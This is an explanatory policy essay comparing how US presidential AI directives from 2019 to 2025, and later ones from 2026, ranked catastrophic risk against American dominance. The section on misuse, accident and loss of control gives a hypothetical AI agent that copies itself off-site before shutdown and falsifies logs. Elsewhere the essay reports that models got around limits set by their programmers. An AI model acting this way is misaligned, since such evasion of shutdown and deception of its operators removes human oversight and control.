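# How United States AI strategy documents ranked risk against dominance from 2019 to 2025

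## The documents and how priorities can be read from them

The artificial intelligence (AI) strategy of the United States federal government rests largely on presidential directives, which are signed instructions from the president to the heads of federal agencies. Most of the strategy is in a dozen documents from 2019 to 2025. Donald Trump issued the first two, Joseph Biden the next three, and Trump the rest after he returned to office in January 2025. The documents address risk, meaning the harm that AI could do through misuse, accident or loss of human control. They also address the country's position relative to its rivals, above all China, using the words "leadership" and "dominance". How the presidents ranked these two concerns, and how much the ranking changed from one president to the next, is disputed.

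Trump's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) set up a program of AI research, training and technical standards. Near the end of his first term, *Executive Order 13960* (2020) set principles for civilian agencies' own use of AI. Biden's main document was *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on safe and trustworthy AI. A year later, his *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, covered defense and intelligence. Six days before leaving office, he signed *Executive Order 14141* (2025), on data centers.

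Trump's second term began with Executive Order 14179, published in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), which called for an action plan within 180 days. The AI Action Plan came out in July with three companion orders. *Executive Order 14318* (2025), which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) analyzed, covers data center permits. Another covers ideological bias in the AI that agencies buy, and the third, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), covers exports. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), on AI for science, followed in November, and *Executive Order 14365* (2025), on a national policy framework, in December. The reference site Ballotpedia has the text of the export and Genesis Mission orders.

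| Document | Date | President | Type | Main addressees | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO 13859 | 11 Feb 2019 | Trump | Executive order | Agencies that research, use, teach or regulate AI | No known revocation |
| EO 13960 | 3 Dec 2020 | Trump | Executive order | Civilian agencies | No known revocation |
| EO 14110 | 30 Oct 2023 | Biden | Executive order | Agencies other than independent regulators | EO 14148 revoked it on 20 Jan 2025 |
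| NSM-25 | 24 Oct 2024 | Biden | National security memorandum | 26 named officials, from the vice president to the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency | NSPM-11 replaced it on 5 June 2026 |
| EO 14141 | 14 Jan 2025 | Biden | Executive order | Defense, Energy, Interior and other agencies | EO 14318 revoked it on 23 July 2025 |
| EO 14179 | 23 Jan 2025 | Trump | Executive order | White House advisers, the budget office, agency heads | No known revocation |
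| AI Action Plan | 23 July 2025 | Trump | Plan | Federal agencies | Not withdrawn, as far as is known |
| EO 14318 (data centers) | 23 July 2025 | Trump | Executive order | Commerce, Interior, Energy, Defense, environmental agencies | No known revocation |
| EO 14319 (ideological bias) | 23 July 2025 | Trump | Executive order | The budget office and agencies that buy AI | No known revocation |
| EO 14320 (exports) | 23 July 2025 | Trump | Executive order | Commerce, with State and others | No known revocation |
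| Genesis Mission order | Nov 2025 | Trump | Executive order | Energy | No known revocation |
| EO 14365 | 11 Dec 2025 | Trump | Executive order | Attorney General, Commerce and other agencies | No known revocation |

None of the Biden documents in the table is still in force. Notes to the United States Code, reproduced by CustomsMobile, record the end of his two executive orders. Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance in the *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Biden, by contrast, seems to have left both of Trump's first-term orders in force.

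In the same month as NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cyber defense, which the White House summarized in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). These two directives are useful to compare with the 2025 texts because AI had advanced a good deal since then but the president had not changed.

### Legal force and authorship

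No statute gives a general definition of an executive order. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service guide, that an order has the force of law only when the president uses a power that the Constitution grants or Congress has delegated. A valid order binds federal officials until a court strikes it down or a president revokes it. Congress can also undo an order that rests on delegated power, or write an order into statute so that the next president cannot revoke it alone.

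A presidential memorandum is legally no weaker than an executive order. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* holds that a directive's effect depends on its substance, whatever its title, and that both kinds stay in force when the administration changes. NSM-25 therefore bound its addressees as firmly as the 2023 order bound the civilian agencies. The practical difference is that the law requires most executive orders to be published in the Federal Register, but requires this of memoranda only when the president decides that they have general legal effect.

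The 2025 Action Plan is a list of recommended actions, and agencies have to carry out only those backed by an order, a statute or a budget. A president can make a plan binding, as Trump did in 2019 when he ordered agencies to implement a plan for protecting American AI technology once he had approved it. The Federal Register text of EO 14179 only tells officials to write a plan and submit it, not to implement it. The companion orders of July 2025 are therefore better evidence of what agencies had to do than the Action Plan itself.

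When Trump revoked EO 14110, the actions agencies had already taken under it stayed in place. In EO 14179 he told his advisers to review all of them, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that obstructed the new policy. He gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. "Revoked" in the table therefore means that the order itself ended, and the status of each action taken under it has to be checked separately.

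Presidents seldom draft these texts themselves. By Richards's account, an agency official or White House aide usually writes the first version, and the Office of Management and Budget circulates it to other agencies. Their comments commonly lead to at least three drafts before Justice Department lawyers review the result. Nothing enforces this procedure, and presidents have issued important orders without it. For national security directives, National Security Council staff collect the agencies' views and give the president options, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Presidential Directives* describes. Transition teams can also prepare drafts before a new president takes office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*. Trump signed EO 14179 three days after his inauguration, which left agencies little time to comment.

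The Action Plan had a wider range of contributors. Trump assigned it to his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser, and the White House invited comments from the public. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* reports that it received more than 10,000. But the White House asked which policies would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", so the public could advise only on how to reach an aim that was already settled.

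A phrase in one of these documents may express the president's conviction, an adviser's, or a compromise between agencies that wanted different things, and readers can rarely tell which from the wording alone.

Part of the record is also secret. NSM-25 came with a classified annex that, according to the public text, covers sensitive matters including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. The 2019 protective plan could be classified in full or in part, and in NSPM-11 Trump ordered a new annex within 90 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) notes that national security directives can stay classified for years or decades after an administration ends.

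Because the annex to NSM-25 is classified, outsiders can conclude more from what the public text contains than from what it omits. If the public text contains a safety test, that test was policy. But the absence of a measure against a particular Chinese program proves very little, because one would expect to find such a measure in the annex. The public text of such a memorandum therefore probably understates the competitive side. This is uncertain because Biden also provided for classified testing of AI models, and some of the secret material may concern risk.

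### Misuse, accident and loss of control

"Risk" in these documents covers misuse, accidents and loss of control. Misuse is deliberate, as when a person with no training in biology gets a chatbot to guide them through growing a dangerous virus. In an accident, nobody intends harm. For example, an AI system that balances a power grid might misread a faulty sensor and black out a region, including its hospitals. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably detect or stop it. For example, an AI agent that maintains a company's servers might copy itself to an outside machine before a planned shutdown and falsify the logs.

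Any of these can be small, as when a scammer misuses AI to clone a voice. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to harm on a mass scale, by any route.

The documents draw these distinctions, though not always by name. In EO 14110, Biden defined a class of powerful models by the dangers they might pose, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and the evasion of human control through deception. NSM-25 refers to "deliberate misuse and accidents" and adds that harm could occur without malicious intent.

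The kind of risk a president has in mind matters for the ranking. Measures against misuse often fit easily with a contest against rivals, because the same safeguards can keep a model's weapons knowledge from both terrorists and a hostile state. Accidents and loss of control come from one's own systems, and preventing them may mean testing longer or releasing later, which can reduce the lead. A document may therefore contain a lot of risk language, such as warnings about foreign hackers, without proposing that American developers give up anything.

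### Four tests for an unstated ranking

Almost none of these texts rank their aims outright. Trump's 2019 order calls American leadership "of paramount importance" to security and the economy, and Biden's 2023 order places "the highest urgency" on governing AI safely, without stating what ranks below either. Safety comes first among the eight principles in the 2023 order, and adoption comes first among the four "pillars" of NSPM-11 (adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability), but neither document states that its list is in order of priority. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads NSPM-11 as a move from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first, an inference that may well be right.

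Four tests make such inferences easier to check:

1. **Purpose test.** What is the document for, according to its opening purpose or policy clause?
2. **Ends-and-means test.** Which aims are wanted for themselves, and which because they serve another? Phrases such as "in order to" and "so that" mark the difference.
3. **Orders test.** Which aims get binding orders with deadlines, and which get only encouragement?
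4. **Conflict test.** When two aims collide, which one gives way? The evidence is in waivers, exemptions and instructions to remove one thing for the sake of another.

An invented clause shows how they work:

> It is the policy of the United States to lead the world in AI so that Americans can enjoy its benefits safely. Within 90 days, the Secretary of Commerce shall publish tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models. Developers are encouraged to run these tests before release. The Secretary may waive any test that would endanger the American lead.

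Under the purpose test, this clause is about leading the world. Under the ends-and-means test, it favors safety, since "so that" makes leadership a means to safe enjoyment. The orders test also favors safety, at least inside the government, because the clause sets a deadline only for the safety tests, though developers may ignore them. But the waiver lets the Secretary drop the testing if it conflicts with keeping the lead, and no provision lets the Secretary put testing first.

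A document's stated ranking is the order of priority that its wording gives to its aims, and the purpose and ends-and-means tests identify it. The operative ranking is the order shown by what the document requires, funds or forbids, and by which aim gives way when two conflict. The wording of the invented clause makes leadership a means to safety, but the waiver puts leadership first whenever safety would reduce the lead. A reader who stopped after the first sentence would wrongly conclude that safety takes priority in practice. Counting how often "safety" or "leadership" occurs would not reveal the waiver either.

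The four tests are not equally strong. Stated ends are often too broad to tell presidents apart. In EO 14179, Trump made dominance the policy "in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security", which formally makes dominance a means. Hardly any president would reject those ends, so the choice of dominance as the means is more informative. The conflict test is the most informative of the four because it involves a forced choice, but the documents offer the least material for it. Their drafters like to present safety and leadership as supporting each other, so the evidence has to come from later decisions in which an administration could not have both.

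The orders test requires attention to an order's wording and to who receives it. The word "shall" alone is weak evidence of priority. Under EO 13859, agency heads "shall consider" AI a research priority, which leaves them wide discretion, while the Secretary of Commerce had 180 days to issue a plan for technical standards. A president can also give orders to agencies far more freely than to companies, over which the office has only the authority that the Constitution or a statute provides. When a document only encourages developers to test their models, the president may have cared little about testing, or the president's lawyers may have seen no power to require it. The fair comparison is between instructions to the same kind of recipient, such as deadlines given to two agencies.

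## Three explanations of the change: reversal, continuity and response to AI progress

Commentators agree that Trump's 2025 texts sound very different from Biden's, but disagree about how much else changed. Some see a reversal, with risk coming first under Biden and dominance since January 2025. Others see continuity, with keeping the American lead the first priority throughout and each president mainly changing the wording and the means. A third explanation is that the documents were responses to what AI could do and what had just happened when officials wrote them, and that another president facing the same news would probably have written something similar.

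Few writers use these labels, and several accept parts of two explanations. For example, an analyst may well think that Trump reversed Biden's policy toward American companies but continued Biden's policy toward China.

### Reversal

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), the fact sheet for EO 14179, makes the case for reversal. It calls Biden's 2023 order "dangerous" and argues that its "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" for companies would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership. The reasoning is that private companies make most of the advances in AI, and that testing and reporting duties take up time that rivals can use to catch up. On this view, Biden had in effect given up some of the American lead to reduce risk.

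Axios reported that at the signing David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, announced a policy "to dominate and to lead the world in AI". It also reported that developers of the most advanced models no longer had to share their safety test results with the government. But agencies had already carried out much of Biden's order.

Vice President JD Vance made the argument abroad in February 2025, telling a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. The R Street Institute, which supports light regulation, praised the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a rejection of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. By July the administration was describing AI as "a race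 to achieve global dominance" on its web page for the *AI Action Plan*.

The White House fact sheet on EO 14179 presents the order as building on Trump's orders of 2019 and 2020. If that is right, Biden's term was the exception, and the 2025 documents restored an earlier preference. Trump's staff had an obvious interest in presenting the order this way, so the claim needs to be checked against the first-term orders.

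Some critics accept that there was a break and deplore it. *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (Brookings, 2025), published a week after the Action Plan, criticizes Trump for letting AI companies write their own rules while adding a vague ideological test for those that sell to the government. It therefore calls the policy "hardly" deregulation. It also contrasts Biden's warning that AI had worsened discrimination with Trump's attack on "toxic" diversity policies, and calls one view the inverse of the other. This is good evidence of a reversal on discrimination but much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because a president could drop every equity rule without dropping any test for weapons knowledge.

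Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, deals with catastrophic risk directly. Abiri, a law professor, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes safer by giving up oversight, because getting ahead of its rivals protects it more than the oversight would. The article argues that this works only if three assumptions hold:

- **The lead lasts.** Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months.
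- **Regulation slows companies down a lot.** Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Much of the research behind this reply concerns environmental regulation, as the article acknowledges, so it may not carry over to AI.
- **The extra speed brings more security than it costs.** Abiri expects the opposite: more cyberattacks and disinformation soon, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control.

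These replies bear on whether putting dominance first is wise, but they don't show that Trump was the one who put it first. Abiri dates the Regulation Sacrifice to 2022 and finds it in many countries, so the argument was already influential while Biden was president.

If the reversal account is right, policy should have changed at Trump's inauguration from favoring safety to favoring speed when the two conflicted, and the change should appear in what the documents required agencies to do as well as in their wording. Evidence against the account would include Biden documents that let officials drop safety measures that threatened the US lead in AI, or Trump orders that kept the important tests and gave agencies deadlines and money to carry them out.

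### Continuity

The continuity account predates the change it is used to explain. In May 2024, six months before the election, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Technology Policy* (2024) described a "substantial and surprising overlap" between Trump's first term and Biden's. Both presidents had made American leadership a priority, called for trustworthy AI in government and used export controls against Chinese technology companies. Biden had often expanded what Trump began. The institute acknowledged two differences, in cooperation with allies and in the broad scope of Biden's 2023 order.

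The institute wrote before the election that Trump might repeal the mandatory testing and reporting in Biden's order, and he did. It also expected whoever won to keep using export controls freely to deny China advanced chips. This second forecast was less accurate, because in July 2025 Trump approved the sale to China of the H20, a powerful AI chip made by the American company Nvidia.

NSM-25, released in October 2024, is the best evidence for this account from Biden's side. In *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, written for the Center for Data Innovation after the memorandum's release, Castro concluded that the administration took the threat of losing the AI race seriously. He thought the memorandum was strongest in its measures to build up American AI and weakest in its plans for international governance. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National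 Security Memorandum on AI Explained* similarly interprets most of the memorandum as detailing how to outcompete China, although Biden never mentions China by name.

The memorandum also contained many safety provisions. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, argued that safety work "will actually enable us to move faster, not slow us down", because officials hesitate to use a system when they aren't sure it is reliable, so testing speeds up adoption. CSIS adds that clear rules reassure staff who are afraid of breaking regulations they don't know about. By the ends-and-means test, this makes safety a means to the lead, at least for the government's own use of AI.

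Jack Corrigan, an analyst at Georgetown University, also read the memorandum as a plan to beat China, but he disapproved of it. In DefenseScoop's *America goes all-in on Big AI*, he complained that national security leaders had accepted the largest AI companies' view of how to win. He feared that by backing only very large models, the government would miss cheaper methods, which China might find first. Corrigan and Castro wanted different policies, so their agreement about the memorandum's aim is unlikely to come from shared politics. Still, a president writing to defense and intelligence agencies would probably dwell on rivals, so NSM-25 alone can't show what Biden put first in his instructions to civilian agencies or his demands on companies.

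Several writers predicted that this part of Biden's policy would outlast his presidency. The Lowy Institute saw a bipartisan consensus on keeping ahead of China, and Breaking Defense (2024) described AI competition with China as common ground between Biden and Trump. Shaw, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, noted that national security policy traditionally changes less than other policy when a new president takes office. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day but left NSM-25 in force for more than sixteen months. That fits these predictions, although he may have left it in force only because other matters were more urgent.

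*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) lists three main areas of continuity after Trump's return: American engagement in setting global technical standards, export controls on advanced chips, and a limited willingness to negotiate with China. It traces the chip controls to 2020, under Trump, and counts four expansions under Biden. According to the paper, the most notable shift "thus far" was that Trump's officials avoided the word "safety".

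These conclusions are less well supported than the paper's method might suggest. Siddiqui and colleagues coded 44 documents line by line, but they collected the documents in April 2024 and used them to compare the United States with China. They compared presidents only in a short background passage, which relies on other people's work and predates the Action Plan.

Some independent evidence supports the idea that "safety" had become an unusable word. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) quotes Kara Frederick, a technology expert from the conservative Heritage Foundation who later joined Trump's staff. She doubted that a "Wild West" had worked well in other areas of technology, but said people had poisoned the term "AI safety". When the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, FedScoop found that its main role seemed more or less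 the same.

According to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page, the center was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered the executive branch in September 2026 to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Names are a poor guide to what such a body does, and a list of its tasks can mislead too. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

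Most analysts of the Action Plan saw both change and continuity. Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* describes a "sharp rhetorical break" but also continuity in helping AI companies grow, getting agencies to use AI and speeding up permits. Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump’s Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025) sees a notable shift away from Biden's safeguards, but continuity in testing models, widening access to computing power and using AI in science. Whitford (2025), a reporter at the news service MLex, also singled out the study and testing of advanced models.

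Of the policies Trump kept, testing is the most informative about whether he still cared about risk. Faster permits and more computing power directly support the US lead in AI, so any president who wanted that lead would keep them. Testing could be a burden, so its survival is harder to explain if Trump had stopped caring about risk.

The continuity account is weak because almost any policy can be described as serving the lead. Takshashila Institution's *Continuity in Competition* (2025) treats Trump's new limits on foreign investment as a continuation of Biden's efforts to hold China back. Yet Just Security reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the H20 sale, which loosened restrictions on China, as keeping rivals "addicted to the American technology stack". If both restricting and selling count as protecting the lead, no decision about China could refute the account. Its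 proponents need to specify in advance what would count as putting the lead second. The best candidate is a decision in which Biden knowingly accepted a slower or smaller American lead for safety, particularly one that Trump later undid. A decision by Trump to give up part of the lead for money or a trade deal would also count against the account.

### Response to AI progress

On the response account, Biden wrote more about catastrophic risk than Trump had because advances in AI had increased that risk. In 2019 the public had no general-purpose chatbot to ask for help with a virus, so Trump had little reason to order tests for that danger. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute describes AI as having become a "mammoth policy topic" in 2023, the year of Biden's main AI order. CSIS similarly observes that NSM-25 concentrates on frontier models and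 mostly ignores the older kinds of AI that had occupied security experts for a decade.

The strongest evidence that policy responded to AI progress comes from the two directives Trump issued in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, published by the Arms Control Association, argues that recent developments led the administration to rethink its hands-off approach and issue the directives. Advanced models had got around limits set by their programmers, and Anthropic had revealed that its model Claude Mythos was extremely good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. Experts soon realized that other companies, including Chinese ones, had or would shortly have similar models.

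Other analysts drew the same connection at the time. Cameron (2026) emphasized the size of the change in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, collected reactions from the Atlantic Council. In it, Will LaRivee suggested that demonstrations like Mythos helped prompt the administration's first concrete steps on AI safety, and Nitansha Bansal thought the order could mark a move from "AI innovation at all costs" to "AI innovation with caution".

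The administration seems to have become more cautious in its foreign policy as well. In October 2026 it dropped its request that American developers withhold early access to new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That could equally be a response to stronger models or a favor to an ally.

Adam Thierer offers a rival explanation for the events of 2026 in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). He sees a "vibe shift" in which the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". The company had refused to let the Defense Department use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk". Klare also counts this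 dispute among the causes. But the dispute was about who controls AI, and a government could want more control over AI companies without becoming more worried about catastrophe. Only the part of the change that followed from new dangers supports the explanation that policy was responding to AI progress.

New evidence can also change a president's measures without changing how he ranks risk against dominance. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren reports that Trump pulled an earlier version of the June order because of concerns that its review period would make American companies less competitive with China, then signed a version with a shorter one. So Trump took the danger seriously enough to act, but limited the review to protect the American lead. Ferren also sees an unresolved disagreement inside the administration about whether to race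 ahead, take control of AI or reduce its worst risks. If he is right, the policy could shift because one group of advisers gained influence over another, even under the same president.

The account explains January 2025 less well. EO 14179 came only three months after NSM-25, and no obvious new evidence that AI had become safer appeared in between. Proponents could point to China instead, since Abiri's figures show Chinese systems catching up fast, and a shrinking lead is a reason to worry about losing it. This is a fair reply, but it makes the account very flexible, because if dangerous models explain caution and Chinese progress explains haste, some recent event will nearly always explain whatever a president did.

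Biden's 2023 order is also difficult to explain as a response to AI progress. It imposed reporting duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computation, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute noted in 2024 that no existing model had reached that threshold. Biden was acting on a forecast of what AI would be able to do, and two presidents can see the same forecast and disagree about whether to act on it because their preferences differ.

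If the ranking of risk against dominance changed sharply at an inauguration, with no matching event in AI, that would count against the explanation that it changed in response to AI progress. It would also count against that explanation if an administration kept its ranking after clear evidence of a new danger.

### Where the accounts part

Each explanation could be right about one period and wrong about another. The three differ on five questions, which the documents and later decisions can help to settle.

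| Question | Reversal | Continuity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was leadership already first in 2019? | Yes, in the White House's version; its critics need no view | Yes | Probably, since AI then posed few catastrophic dangers |
| Did the Biden texts put risk above the lead? | Yes | No, safety mainly served the lead | Only as far as new models seemed dangerous |
| How much risk work survived in 2025? | Little | Most of it, often under other names | Whatever the known dangers still called for |
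| What does the treatment of China show? | Rivalry overrides safety only from 2025 | One aim throughout, with changing tools | Policy follows China's progress |
| Does one administration change its ranking when the evidence changes? | Not without a change of people or politics | No, it changes only its methods | Yes |

Asking whether Trump already put leadership first in 2019 does little to separate reversal from continuity, because the White House and the continuity writers both expect that he did. But if he did, his return to office may be enough to explain his 2025 texts, without any change in what he wanted.

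Before the 2024 election, the Foreign Policy Research Institute suggested that Trump's and Biden's rhetoric had differed more than their policies, but that Trump's policies might move closer to his rhetoric in a second term because he would have different people around him. A break in 2025 could therefore come from new staff even if Trump's own preferences had stayed the same.

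## Was leadership already the first aim in 2019 and 2020?

Leadership was already the stated policy in 2019. In *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Federal Register text of EO 13859, Trump committed the government to "sustain and enhance" the country's leadership in AI research and use. He reused the phrase in 2025, with "dominance" in place of "leadership". It is harder to tell how he ranked leadership against catastrophic risk, because none of the public first-term documents discusses AI causing harm on a mass scale. They discuss more ordinary problems, such as biased, insecure or unreliable systems.

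### Executive Order 13859

Trump set out five principles for the policy. The government must drive technological breakthroughs, develop technical standards while reducing barriers to "the safe testing and deployment" of AI, and train workers. It must also foster public trust while protecting civil liberties, privacy and American values. It must open foreign markets to American AI companies while keeping critical technology away from rivals, whom he did not name. Trump did not say what should happen when a sale abroad would help a rival.

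The order treats trust and civil liberties both as a means and as limits. In the fourth principle they are a means, since agencies must protect them "in order to fully realize the potential of AI technologies". People who distrust AI won't use it, and the country then loses the benefits. Elsewhere they are limits, as when Trump told agencies to reduce barriers to AI "while protecting" civil liberties and privacy. An official can drop a means that stops being useful, but has to respect a limit even when it hinders other goals. The order doesn't settle which role takes precedence.

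The six objectives are more practical: investment in research, access to federal data and computing power, fewer barriers to the use of AI, secure technical standards, training, and a plan to protect the American advantage. Safety comes up mostly in connection with data. For example, agencies that release data have to consider whether combining several harmless datasets could create a danger. The objective on standards mentions "malicious actors" as people who might attack AI systems, rather than use AI to attack something else.

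Tasks with deadlines are the most informative under the orders test. The table lists the tasks that Trump wanted done within a set time after signing. The Select Committee is a group of federal officials who coordinate AI policy.

| Deadline | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Budget office | Ask the public which federal data and models researchers need, and investigate what limits access |
| 90 days | Select Committee | Recommend steps on AI education and the workforce |
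| 120 days | Budget office | Update guidance on inventories of data and source code |
| 120 days | National security adviser | Give the president a plan to protect the American advantage |
| 180 days | Select Committee | Report on cloud computing for federally funded research |
| 180 days | Agencies | Consider how to improve the data that researchers most want |
| 180 days | Budget office | Issue guidance on regulating AI |
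| 180 days | Commerce | Issue a plan for technical standards |

None of these tasks was to find out what harm AI could do. The standards plan came closest, because it was meant to support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems". Commerce finished it on time, in August 2019. The budget office issued its final guidance on regulation fifteen months late, though it first had to publish a draft for comment.

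The White House science office described the order in much the same way. In slides that the privacy group EPIC (2021) obtained through a freedom of information request, officials said the order's purpose was to "promote and protect" American AI. They listed six lines of work, including "removing regulatory barriers", and none was about risk.

Spending is less informative. Trump told research agencies to budget an "appropriate" amount for AI, without naming a figure. According to AIhub's *USA releases American AI Initiative annual report* (2020), federal spending on AI research outside defense was $973.5 million for 2020. This total doesn't separate safety research from other AI research, so it can't show how officials ranked them.

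The national AI research plan that the White House published in June 2019 kept safety on the research agenda. It carried over all seven strategies of the 2016 plan, written under President Obama, including one on the safety and security of AI systems, according to EPIC's *White House Updates National AI Research and Development Plan* (2019). The 2019 plan set priorities for research funding and did not require companies to do anything.

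### The security memorandum of February 2019

On the day he signed EO 13859, Trump also issued a national security memorandum, *Protecting the United States Advantage in Artificial Intelligence and Related Critical Technologies*. The Federation of American Scientists lists its title and date but no number or text. Outsiders know about it mainly from EO 13859, which refers to it in two sections.

The memorandum called for the protection plan in the table, and the national security adviser had to organize the work. Once Trump approved the plan, every agency that had received the memorandum was to apply it to all its AI activities, "including those conducted pursuant to this order". This is the closest EO 13859 comes to a rule for conflicts between its aims. Agencies had to open their data and models to outside researchers, which could also help foreign competitors, and the protection plan covered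 that work. No public text of the plan is known, so it is unknown whether protection took priority in practice.

The White House's *National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2020), which covers AI and nineteen other fields, again divides the work into promoting American technology and protecting it. It accuses China of stealing technology and diverting it to the Chinese military. A short section on "technology risk management" covers risks to national security from technologies that are too new or too widespread for the United States to lead in, but it doesn't cover harm that American technology might itself do.

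In its statement announcing the strategy, the White House also said that "American dominance in science and technology is more important now than ever". The word "dominance" was therefore already in use in Trump's first term, but in a press statement about technology in general. In 2025 Trump put it into the policy clause of an executive order on AI.

### Executive Order 13960

In December 2020, a month after losing the election, Trump signed an order on how civilian agencies should use AI themselves. It has much more to say about safeguards than EO 13859. According to the Federal Register text, agencies must follow nine principles. Their AI has to be:

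- lawful and respectful of American values;
- purposeful, with benefits that "significantly outweigh the risks";
- accurate, reliable and effective;
- safe, secure and resilient;
- understandable;
- responsible and traceable, with clear human roles;
- regularly monitored;
- transparent;
- accountable.

The principle on monitoring includes a modest precaution against loss of control. Agencies "shall" test their systems regularly, and there "should" be ways to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The word "should" makes this second duty weaker than the testing requirement.

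The order also required each agency to publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses, leaving out classified and sensitive ones. Agencies had to check the listed systems against the principles and, within 120 days of completing an inventory, plan to fix or retire any that fell short. By the conflict test, the order put safeguards before use. But retiring a faulty AI system used for benefits barely reduces the United States' lead in AI, so this was an easy choice compared with delaying a powerful new model.

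Trump again justified the safeguards as a way to encourage adoption. The order states that the "ongoing adoption and acceptance of AI will depend significantly on public trust", and that agencies must "therefore" use AI in a way that earns it. The same sentence also requires them to protect privacy and civil rights, so trust was not the only aim.

EO 13960 did not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or any national security systems. The Defense Department had adopted its own ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the intelligence agencies had adopted theirs in July. But the order still left out the uses where a failure could kill the most people and where rivalry with China mattered most. It is therefore good evidence that Trump's officials took ordinary AI failures seriously, but it helps little in judging how they would have weighed safety against a military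 advantage.

### The 2020 guidance on regulation

The clearest ranking from these years is in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), the document on regulating private companies' AI that EO 13859 had called for. The budget director, Russell Vought, issued it two weeks after the election. He told agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard", arguing in part that this could undermine America's position as the global leader in AI innovation.

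Vought wrote that narrow, evidence-based rules aimed at specific risks could help American companies stay competitive. He also listed ten principles for regulators, beginning with public trust and including fairness, transparency and safety. But he told agencies to consider a new rule only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary, and to look at alternatives such as pilot programs and voluntary standards. Agencies had to justify regulating, but companies did not have to show that a product was safe before releasing it.

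Under the guidance, agencies should also compare the danger from an AI system with the danger that would exist without it. For example, if self-driving trucks would kill 80 people a year on routes where human drivers kill 100, the rules "presumably should permit" the trucks because they would reduce total deaths. A risk is unacceptable if it could cause "unacceptable harm", or if its expected costs exceed its expected benefits.

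This method works well for trucks, because regulators know how often human drivers crash, but less well for rare disasters. Nobody in 2020 could have estimated with any confidence how much harm to expect if a chatbot made it slightly easier to create a dangerous virus, and an agency that needed evidence before acting would probably have waited. An agency could have acted sooner by citing "unacceptable harm", but Vought did not define the phrase.

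Outside readers noticed the emphasis on innovation. The law firm Wiley called the approach "relatively light touch" in *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition to a New Administration*. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* praised the guidance as reasoned and nuanced, but raised concerns about its long-term effect on AI regulation.

In 2020, officials put leadership ahead of the risks they had in mind, at least in their dealings with companies. Vought told agencies not to "needlessly" hamper innovation, which still allowed rules they could justify.

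### Why catastrophic risk is missing

Catastrophic risk may be absent from these documents because officials knew about it and ranked it low, or because AI was so limited that the risk had not yet come up as a policy question.

The idea was already available, which supports the first reading. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, recounts that the White House science office under Obama had discussed "General AI", meaning a future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. The office had recommended research on how to manage the challenges of such systems. Academics were also working on the subject, including Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018).

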